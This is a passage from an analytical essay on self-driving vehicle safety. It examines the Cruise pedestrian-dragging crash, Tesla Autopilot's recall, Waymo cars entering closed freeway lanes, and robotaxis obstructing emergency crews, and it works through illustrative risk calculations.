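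The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case because of the recall and Cruise's end of operations, without ruling on whether the cars had been careful enough.

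### Malfunction, insufficiency or foreseeable hazard

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. If only a failure counts as a malfunction, there was no hazard as ISO 26262 defines it. But ISO 26262 also counts unintended behaviour as malfunctioning, and Cruise says that pulling over was "not the desired post-collision response". On that reading, the car malfunctioned even though every component worked. Many engineers would also call the wrong label in the map a fault, but Exponent lists the resulting error only as a contributing factor.

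ISO 21448 fits the crash better. Koopman takes Exponent's finding as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The lidars could not detect someone right in front of the bumper, which was a technical limit, and the triggering condition was a person lying there with one leg sticking out to the side. The specification arguably also had a gap, since the software could move the car after a collision without first locating the person. These labels are easy to apply afterwards, but applying them before the crash would have required someone to think of the scenario or come across it in testing.

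Whether anyone could have foreseen the crash depends on how much detail the description includes. Hardly anybody would have predicted the whole sequence, with a driver who doesn't brake, a woman carried over a car's roof, a raised leg and a wrong map label. Koopman reports that Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her through that sequence. But a person ending up under a car that has just hit them is an ordinary result of a collision. Cruise had prepared for this with software that was supposed to keep the car still after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but the company missed a way in which the software could misclassify a frontal collision as a side one.

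### A freak event or a missing precaution

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". This view has some merit. Quinn Emanuel states that it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Pulling over is also often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets.

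Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month later, still refers to a "singular incident", but it estimates that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have between one such collision every two years and five every year.

Regardless of how rare the event was, Koopman and Widen consider it highly problematic to move a car before locating a pedestrian it has just hit. Koopman would have had the car wait for remote staff to approve any movement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same suggestion and adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car.

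This is the better argument, because nobody needs to predict a hit-and-run driver to adopt such a rule, and Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. By the standard of a reasonable human driver, the robotaxi could be excused for hitting the woman but not for dragging her. Under the rule, robotaxis would sometimes block a lane after hitting a traffic cone, but a short wait for staff who can connect within five seconds is justified when the object might be a person.

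### Why rare hazards survive testing

A rule that a car must stay still until someone has located the person covers many hazards at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Developers also find and fix hazards one at a time, but on public roads this may never be enough. New hazards keep appearing as people bring new vehicles, clothing and habits onto the street. Koopman and Widen also worry about the heavy tail, the many very rare hazards that are hard to find by testing.

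Suppose a robotaxi in one city faces ten types of hazard and meets each type once in 100,000 miles on average. In a second city it faces 10,000 types and meets each once in 100 million miles. Overall it meets hazards equally often in both cities, about once every 10,000 miles:

10 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/10,000

The developer now tests the car for 10 million miles in each city and permanently fixes every type of hazard it meets. If encounters are random and independent, the probability of missing a particular type is e⁻ⁿ, where n is the average number of encounters with that type over the whole test. In the first city n is 100, so the test will almost certainly find all ten types, and almost no risk remains. In the second city n is 0.1, so the probability of missing each type is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.905. Roughly 9,050 of the 10,000 types remain unfixed, and the car still meets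 one of them about once every 11,000 miles.

The test produces about 1,000 encounters in either city. In the first, the car encounters the same ten types of problem about a hundred times each. In the second, it encounters some 950 different types, and fixing them all would reduce the risk by less than 10 per cent. Removing 90 per cent of the risk there would take about 230 million miles of testing. Engineers can get some idea of which city they are in by checking how often problems repeat. If most of the problems in a long test have occurred only once, many more probably have yet to be found.

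The example is optimistic because it assumes that every fix works, no fix creates a new hazard and the city never changes. It also treats all hazards as equally severe. Real roads have both common and rare hazards, and nobody knows how much of the risk comes from the rare ones. Cruise's defect seems to belong to this heavy tail of rare hazards. At the company's estimated rate, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 per cent.

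Testing is still useful in the second city, because the developer could see how often the car meets hazards there and decide not to release it. But testing wouldn't be a practical way to lower that rate.

### Safety at release and safety in service

If many hazards are still unknown when a car goes on sale, it is less clear what it means to call the car safe on that day. One answer is that safety should remain a finding made at release, because whoever decides whether the cars may carry passengers can use only the evidence available then. If the definition of safety includes corrections that engineers will make later, nobody can check the claim when that decision is made. A company might also release an immature car and promise to fix it on the road. People who never agreed to take part in a test would then be exposed to its undiscovered hazards, and some of them would get hurt.

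Defenders of this view can add that a release decision doesn't require a complete list of hazards if tests show that the total risk is low enough. Regulators can also require companies to monitor their cars and recall defective ones without making those duties part of the definition of "safe".

Koopman and Widen, by contrast, regard gaps in the requirements as inevitable in deployed systems. They think a definition of safety should cover how developers manage those gaps and keep updating the vehicle as its surroundings change. Even an accurate measurement of total risk goes out of date as traffic and software change.

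Cruise's response to the crash supports them. The fleet's software was presumably no more dangerous on 3 October than it had been two days earlier, but by that morning more than 100 employees knew that a car had dragged a pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall record. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later.

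Cruise later estimated that every million miles driven in the meantime carried a 1 to 10 per cent chance of another such collision. Accepting that risk might have been defensible, but the two executives did so more than three weeks before the company had estimated it. A definition of safety covers their decision if it includes detecting and correcting hazards in service, but not if it treats safety purely as a finding made at release.

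A safety finding at release is still necessary, but it should be provisional, and the developer should state beforehand what evidence would lead it to withdraw the cars. Performance indicators like those UL 4600 requires could provide some of that evidence. For example, a company could count how often its cars move within a second of any collision, however minor, and investigate each case before anyone gets trapped. Cruise did search its driving records and run simulations to find out when the defect could recur, but this work began after the crash and took about three weeks.

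## Driving outside the design limits: Tesla Autopilot and robotaxis in construction zones

A safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", but this definition doesn't specify who keeps the system in that environment. That used to be the human operator's job. Tesla's Autopilot still depends on a driver, who may have stopped paying attention, and a robotaxi has no driver. In both cases American regulators had to decide whether driving outside the intended conditions was a fault in the vehicle.

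### What Autopilot left to the driver

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla states that Autosteer is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", unless it is working with a separate feature for city streets. Drivers could still switch Autosteer on elsewhere.

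NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven Teslas using it had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. It widened the investigation in June 2022 under the number EA22-002 and closed it in April 2024.

| Stage | Crashes counted | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, investigation widened | Collisions with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles | 14 | 15 | 1 |
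| April 2024, investigation closed | Crashes in three broader categories | 467 | 54 | 14 |
| April 2024, check of the remedy opened | Crashes in the same categories after the remedy | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The total rose to 467 mainly because NHTSA looked at more kinds of crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489, for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or insufficient data. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 did so after the driver inadvertently switched Autosteer off. All 14 deaths occurred in the first group. The injury total is probably too low, because the breakdown in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists injuries only for crashes up to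 August 2022.

Some Teslas were clearly outside their design limits when they crashed. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 106 crashes closely and found that in about a quarter, the main factor was using Autopilot where the owner's manual warns of limitations, such as in snow or on roads that are not limited-access highways. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry that was turning across a rural highway. Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic and so exclude this kind of collision.

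But the crashes that prompted the investigation all happened on controlled-access highways, so restricting Autopilot to those roads would not have prevented any of them. They violated a different condition of the "given application", that the driver is paying attention. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven cases with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash, yet all of them had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash.

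These drivers had passed the car's attention checks without watching the road. The larger set of crashes shows the same pattern, since in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA also found Autopilot unusual among comparable systems because it combined weak checks on the driver with few restrictions on use. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver steered anyway, whereas the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

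Tesla maintains that the driver operates the car and is responsible for it. Nobody knows Autopilot's true crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. The investigation therefore can't show whether people were safer with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA relied instead on the pattern of avoidable crashes. It had already stated in 2022 that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

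### A remedy that still relies on the driver

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, although it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. Its recall report describes the defect as controls that may not be "sufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on drivers who use Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls such as stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention have the feature suspended.

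The car must be able to identify roughly what kind of road it is on to apply extra checks off controlled-access highways. Tesla could therefore have prevented Autosteer from engaging on roads outside its design limits, as it already did when certain other conditions were not met, but the update left the choice of road to the driver. Such a restriction could cause problems, since maps contain errors and a feature that switches itself off where the road changes can catch a driver unprepared.

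On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 further crashes and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes do not give a rate, because nobody has divided them by the miles driven. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, by January 2026. This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers have become more attentive or stopped using Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for.

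### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It owns the cars and decides where they may go, so it cannot say that a driver chose the road.

Waymo's trouble on freeways began in Phoenix in April 2026, when its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones on six occasions. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month. He told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that there were signs, lights and police in the distance and that the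 car sped up.

Waymo suspended freeway service in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and in June it recalled the software of all 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a human. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway. These faults could occur together, but only the first is a perception problem. Better cameras would not fix the second, in which a car detects the cones but drives between them because it gives priority to avoiding, say, a slow lorry.

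The new software was meant to correct both faults, and it made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries,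 and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It then filed two more recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand and followed a collision involving an officer.

### Why a car may not notice that it has left its limits

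A car can respond to reaching a design limit only if its software detects that something relevant has changed. Koopman and Widen consider detecting the change harder than stopping safely. Software trained on examples learns the distinctions that matter in those examples and may ignore ones that are missing from them. If few people in the training images wear yellow, for instance, the software might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

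Their other example is the yellow tape that emergency crews stretch across a street. The software may detect the tape correctly but treat it as flimsy plastic that is safe to hit. Robotaxis in San Francisco have dragged such tape down the street.

Low confidence would be a useful warning, but the software may be confident and wrong. Many classifiers give every category they know a score, *s*, and turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

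probability of category *i* = e^(*sᵢ*) / sum of e^(*s*) over all categories

Suppose a classifier knows only litter, barriers and vehicles, and gives the tape scores of 4, 1 and 0. It has no category for "keep out", so it divides all the probability among these three wrong answers. The probability of litter is then 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 94 per cent, and a rule that slows the car whenever confidence falls below 80 per cent would not take effect.

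Developers can add a second check that measures how far a scene differs from the training data. But almost every street differs from the training data in some way, for example because a bus carries a new advertisement. A check that is too sensitive keeps stopping the car for harmless differences, while a less sensitive one may miss the tape, so someone still has to specify which differences matter.

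Waymo's problem was only partly of this kind, because people who work on self-driving cars know about construction zones. In 2024 Koopman and Widen had already described a lane that looks open but that a robotaxi should avoid because the lanes beside it have "road closed" signs. The seven cars in May made much the same mistake. Knowing about this type of hazard in advance evidently did not ensure that the software would recognise every instance or give it enough weight.

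### Refusing to start, noticing an exit and responding to it

Keeping a vehicle within its limits involves three tasks, and a vehicle can do one well and fail at another.

Refusing to start a trip is usually the easiest way to keep a car within its design limits, because the car is stationary and the relevant facts are often available beforehand. A robotaxi company can check the weather forecast and the list of planned roadworks before it sends a car out. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars off those ramps without better cameras. The check depends on current information, and it cannot cover a closure that a road crew sets up during the trip.

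The car must then notice if conditions change on the way. Sometimes the developers have foreseen a condition but not its timing, such as heavy rain on a day with a sunny forecast. They can build and test a rain detector. It is much harder to build a detector for something they have not thought of, like the tape in the earlier example.

A system can detect a hazard and still respond badly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA, as reported in Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, Waymo's cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping. In the emergency-scene crashes, by contrast, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, which left an inattentive driver almost no time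 to take over.

On a freeway, even a correct decision can come too late. A car at 65 mph (29 metres per second) needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If it recognises a line of cones only 80 metres ahead, it will still be doing about 43 mph when it reaches them. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop it in 60 metres, but the driver behind might not react in time. The fallback must therefore account for the traffic and whether there is a clear hard shoulder, and it may have only a second or two.

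### Whether safety should include enforcing the limits

Under the narrower definition, a vehicle is safe if its risk is acceptable within its operational design domain. The manufacturer has to describe the domain, show that the risk there is acceptable and tell users where the limits are. The advantages are that engineers know what to test and a company unsure about snow can exclude it. The arrangement can work well when a trained person operates the machine and has the time and information to stay within its limits.

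Without such a person, the definition allows a robotaxi to be called "safe" on open freeways even if it spends part of the night on closed ones, where the claim does not apply. A manufacturer could also make its vehicle safer under the definition by excluding difficult conditions from the claim, without doing anything to keep the vehicle out of them.

Koopman and Widen want a definition of safety that covers enforcement of the design limits. The manufacturer would then have to show that the vehicle can perform all three tasks and that it prevents misuse, such as switching on a highway-only system on a road with cross traffic. They would still allow a safety case to assign enforcement to a human operator where appropriate. For Autopilot, Tesla would have needed more than a warning in the manual; it would have needed evidence that ordinary drivers supervise the car and keep to the intended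 roads.

One objection is that this duty has no clear stopping point. An operational design domain is a finite description, and everything else lies outside it, including floods, wildfires and objects nobody has invented yet. If a manufacturer must ensure safety in all of these, it can never show that it has finished. For example, to get California's freeway ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", according to CBS News. Waymo can test how its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but "other roadway situations" could include almost anything.

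Under the wider definition, Koopman and Widen ask only that a vehicle outside its design limits respond reasonably, for example by pulling over somewhere safe. It doesn't have to continue its journey. They do not specify how good the response must be or how often the vehicle may fail to detect that it needs to respond.

Regulators could require cars to pass a list of tests. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether it meets the requirements. Manufacturers would then know when they had done enough, and a test with cones and closed ramps would be worthwhile. But a car could pass every test and still drive through a hazard that the tests didn't cover.

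Another possibility is to limit the total risk from leaving the domain. Suppose a robotaxi leaves its domain once every 10,000 miles and notices nine times out of ten. If an unnoticed exit injures someone once in 1,000 cases and a noticed one once in 10,000, the risk is:

1/10,000 × (0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/10,000) = 0.000000019 injuries per mile

That is one injury every 53 million miles. A car that detected every time it left its domain would cause one every 100 million miles, and any further improvement would have to come from leaving the domain less often or responding better. The developer can stop when the total injury rate meets the acceptance criterion, without listing everything that might lie outside the domain.

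These numbers are hard to measure because a car does not record an exit from its design limits that it fails to detect. The company has to find these cases through police reports, passenger complaints and staff reviews of a random sample of trips. Its estimate will be rough, especially for rare conditions, but it is a better basis for putting driverless cars on a freeway than a safety case that assumes they will stay out of closed lanes.

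## Harm without a crash: robotaxis that block fire engines and stall in groups

A robotaxi usually stops when it is outside the conditions it was designed for or cannot determine what to do next. Stopping makes a collision less likely, but the stopped car can block people who urgently need the road. In San Francisco, stationary robotaxis have delayed fire engines, ambulances and buses. Most of these incidents involved no crash and so do not appear in crash statistics.

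### What firefighters recorded in 2023

By 8 August 2023, San Francisco's firefighters had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work. The local news site Mission Local (2023) published the reports. Crews at first used a general form headed "Unusual Occurrence", but in June the fire department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Koopman and Widen give a later total of 74.

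*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), by the City and County of San Francisco, divides the incidents into five kinds. The examples below come from the firefighters' reports.

| Kind of interference | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Stopping in the path of a crew on its way to an emergency | A Waymo turned in front of a fire engine with its siren on and stopped for about a minute |
| Blocking a fire station | A driverless car kept an engine inside its station for more than eight minutes |
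| Driving into a fire scene | A Cruise car stopped on a hose, between a crew and its engine |
| Hitting or nearly hitting crew or equipment | A firefighter guiding an engine backwards had to get out of a Cruise car's way, and the engine then hit a parked car |
| Driving unpredictably near an emergency | A Waymo made room for a fire engine, then turned sharply and accelerated towards its rear |

The reported delays ranged from 30 seconds to about half an hour, and even 30 seconds can matter. In July, a Cruise car stood where a ladder truck needed to park beside a burning block of flats with people inside. A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way, but moving a robotaxi may require a phone call. In May, one firefighter leaned through a Waymo's window to speak to a remote attendant, who said neither of them could move the car, and the window closed on the firefighter while they were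 still talking.

The reports cover only what crews noticed and wrote down. The department was arguing against a planned expansion of robotaxi services, which may have encouraged crews to report. But nobody else was publishing a count. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars impeded emergency crews, and Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* notes that state regulators tracked collisions but not blocked streets or fire engines. In September two members of Congress asked NHTSA to collect such data, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023).

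Koopman and Widen state that no incident was definitively shown to have harmed anyone. They presumably mean harm from delay or distraction, because the 74 reports include a collision with a fire engine, and they separately describe a crash of this kind in which a robotaxi passenger was injured.

### From North Beach to the power cut of December 2025

On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion of robotaxi service in San Francisco. That same week, a long line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in the city's North Beach district and clogged its streets. According to Koopman and Widen, the stoppage was blamed on a concert that had overloaded the mobile network and cut off the cars' communications. The concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster knocked out communications or traffic lights.

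On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

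Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. This worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm requests began to arrive much faster than usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 pm. It points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

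*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the evening. The agency, which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

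Three of the incidents directly affected the fire department. Firefighters had to move a Waymo that was in their way at the substation fire. Another held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a crew on its way to a building fire, although the city had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. SFMTA does not report what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance, and it concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

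### The regulator's demand of July 2026

In a letter dated 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the preceding months. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones. NHTSA called a car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public" and told developers to concentrate on the problem immediately. It set no deadline for a fix, but planned to meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions and threatened enforcement against any that did not address significant safety concerns.

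The letter rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and calls the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The term fits a car that drives into a fire scene because its software does not recognise flares, but it fits less well when a car stops as its designers intended.

### Why the definitions miss a stationary car

A Waymo waiting at a dark junction was behaving as designed, and it could block an ambulance without any part failing. It was therefore not a hazard under ISO 26262, which covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, but Koopman and Widen point out that it generally assumes losses will come mainly from crashes.

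The definition of harm is less of an obstacle. ISO 26262 covers damage to a person's health, which includes heart damage that a patient suffers because an ambulance came late. But engineers grade severity and controllability by imagining the people in and around the vehicle. Nothing in the method prompts them to consider a patient who was already ill, may be a mile away, and cannot get the car to move.

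The industry's term for a safe stop, "minimal risk condition", has a similar gap. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has been pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as one. He argues that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4.

### A stop that protects the car and endangers a patient

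Suppose a robotaxi reaches a dark junction. If it crosses without asking for help, the chance that it seriously injures someone is 0.5 in a million. If it waits for a remote worker, that chance falls to 0.1 in a million. Waiting therefore prevents 0.4 serious injuries per million crossings.

Now suppose an ambulance on a life-threatening call needs that lane, and has no way round, once every 50,000 minutes on average, or about once in five weeks. Each minute of delay raises the patient's chance of death or lasting injury by 1 in 200. An ambulance that arrives during the wait arrives halfway through it on average, so the average delay is half the wait. For a wait of *T* minutes, the expected harm to patients is:

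*T*/50,000 × *T*/2 × 1/200

On a normal evening the car gets an answer in half a minute, and the expected harm is 0.0125 per million waits. During a power cut it might wait ten minutes. Emergency calls also increase (San Francisco's fire department received 58 per cent more than usual on the day of the blackout). If ambulances then need the lane one and a half times as often, a ten-minute wait raises the expected harm to 7.5 per million waits.

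| What the car does | Serious injuries in crashes, per million | Deaths or lasting injuries from delay, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses without asking | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Waits half a minute on a normal evening | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
| Waits ten minutes in a power cut | 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

In terms of crashes alone, waiting is five times safer than crossing, however long the wait. When we include the harm to patients whose ambulances are delayed, waiting is still the better choice on a normal evening but much the worse one in a power cut. This harm grows with the square of the waiting time, because a longer wait makes it more likely that an ambulance will arrive and also delays it for longer. In the power cut, waiting becomes worse than crossing after about two minutes and twenty seconds.

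All these numbers are invented, and the harm per minute is especially uncertain because it varies greatly between patients. As a guide to the time scale, San Francisco's target is for an ambulance to reach a life-threatening emergency within ten minutes, according to the San Francisco Fire Department.

### Why a fleet's risk is not the sum of its cars' risks

Suppose a company runs 800 robotaxis, and each is stalled for a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the stalls are independent, on average fewer than one car is stalled at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more stalled at once is about one in 70 million. If the stalls all come from a single nine-hour power cut, all 800 cars are stalled together. Each car is still stalled for about nine hours a year, so an engineer who examined the cars one by one could not tell the two fleets apart.

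When several robotaxis stall for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure, although here nothing in the cars has to break. All the cars have the same software, depend on the same remote staff and encounter the same traffic lights that are out. Adding up the risks of individual cars gives the right average number of stalls, but the harm depends on how many happen together. An ambulance can often get round one stationary car, but it may have no way through if the next street is blocked too.

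The cars also share a limited number of remote assistants. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If each could handle one request a minute and 80 requests arrived every minute, the queue would grow by ten a minute. A new request would wait more than two minutes after a quarter of an hour, and more than four after half an hour. A small overload is therefore enough to make a sensible precaution cause the kind of harmful wait described in the example.

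The power cut also affected Waymo's means of recovery. Its own facilities lost power, so it had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. He thinks this order is hard to manage if a company's systems treat each car as independent, and he suspects that managing it poorly can make delays longer than a staff shortage would.

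### Safety or traffic management

Koopman and Widen describe road traffic as an ad hoc sociotechnical system, a mixture of people, organisations and machines that nobody designed as a whole. A human driver who sees a large fire a few streets ahead may turn off to avoid the chaos, but a robotaxi that doesn't recognise what the smoke means may carry on and get in the firefighters' way. Koopman and Widen would count this obstruction as a safety problem even if the car never touches anyone, and their wider definition of loss includes negative effects on society.

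Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the Commission's rulemaking should address. This was partly a claim about the scope of the rulemaking, and Waymo added that it had already identified improvements. In its public account, Waymo likewise describes congestion as the main effect of the delays. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility" for "communication gaps" on the evening of the blackout.

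One can reasonably argue that such effects are matters of traffic management or service quality rather than safety. A car designer doesn't know where ambulances will be needed, which streets the city will close or how many crews will be on duty. If safety includes every consequence of a car being in the road, no manufacturer could finish the analysis. Koopman and Widen themselves accept that analysing all the hazards at this level is usually beyond the scope and resources of a vehicle safety team. Human drivers also block ambulances, and broken-down lorries obstruct traffic.

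The lack of proven injuries is weak evidence that the incidents posed no risk. Suppose each of the 74 incidents in the fire department's count had delayed help for a critically ill person by two minutes, and each minute of delay carried a 1 in 200 chance of causing death or lasting injury. Each incident would then have had a 1 per cent chance of causing such harm, but there would still be about a 48 per cent chance that none of them did. Many of the incidents actually delayed nobody in danger, which makes a record without injuries even less surprising. If someone did die after a delay, it would be hard to prove that the person would have lived without it.

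Analysing a whole city is difficult, which is a good reason to limit what a designer must predict, but the definition of safety should still cover a delayed ambulance. Waymo chose to make its cars wait in the road for an answer, and it could have worked out what would happen if too many of them asked at once. On the night of the blackout, a stalled Waymo held up one of the city's transit vehicles for 41 minutes. A city can reasonably treat that kind of delay as a service problem rather than a safety problem, unless it also puts someone in danger.

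### Rules on behaviour

Koopman and Widen propose rules on what a car may do, so that designers do not have to calculate every effect on the city. For example, one rule could require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine is nearby with its lights and siren on, even if the robotaxi's software detects no risk of collision. Another could keep robotaxis off a street where one has already got stuck.

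California already requires human drivers to give way to emergency vehicles using lights and sirens, with a $490 fine for failing to do so, and prohibits stopping in junctions or within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway. Drivers can follow these rules without estimating a patient's chance of survival. A newer state law, AB 1777, covers driverless cars at emergency scenes and requires a 30-second response. At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted that requirement with the wait of more than 50 minutes on Waymo's hotline.

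Rules of this kind are also easier to test than a claim about a whole city. NHTSA's planned standards for driving competence could include them, and Streetsblog USA argues that the tests should cover exceptional situations and set limits on what a remote operator may authorise. A track test can show whether a car clears a lane for a siren, but the rules also have to cover the company, because no track test can show whether 70 people can respond to 829 cars. SFMTA wants companies to draw up emergency plans that expand with their fleets and to rehearse them with the city. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Edward Markey reports that companies' standards for remote staff vary widely (Markey, 2026).

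However, rules can conflict. A car should clear the lane for a siren, but not while a person is underneath it, as one was in the Cruise dragging crash. A rule also helps only if the car can obey it, and a robotaxi boxed in by other stalled robotaxis can't clear the lane.

Waymo's main remedy for the queue is that, in a regional power cut, it can now tell the whole fleet to cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation. On the invented figures above, this is clearly the safer choice, because crossing unaided would have to be about 15 times more dangerous than assumed to make a ten-minute wait safer. But the instruction is itself a common cause, because if crossing unaided turns out to be dangerous at some kinds of dark junction, every Waymo car in the area will take that risk on the same evening.

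## Traffic law and fairness: rolling stops, school buses and who bears the risk

Most drivers obey traffic law without working out the risk each time. The designers of a computer driver can work it out in advance and may decide, as Tesla's did in 2020, that a full stop at an empty junction is pointless.

### A feature designed to roll through stop signs

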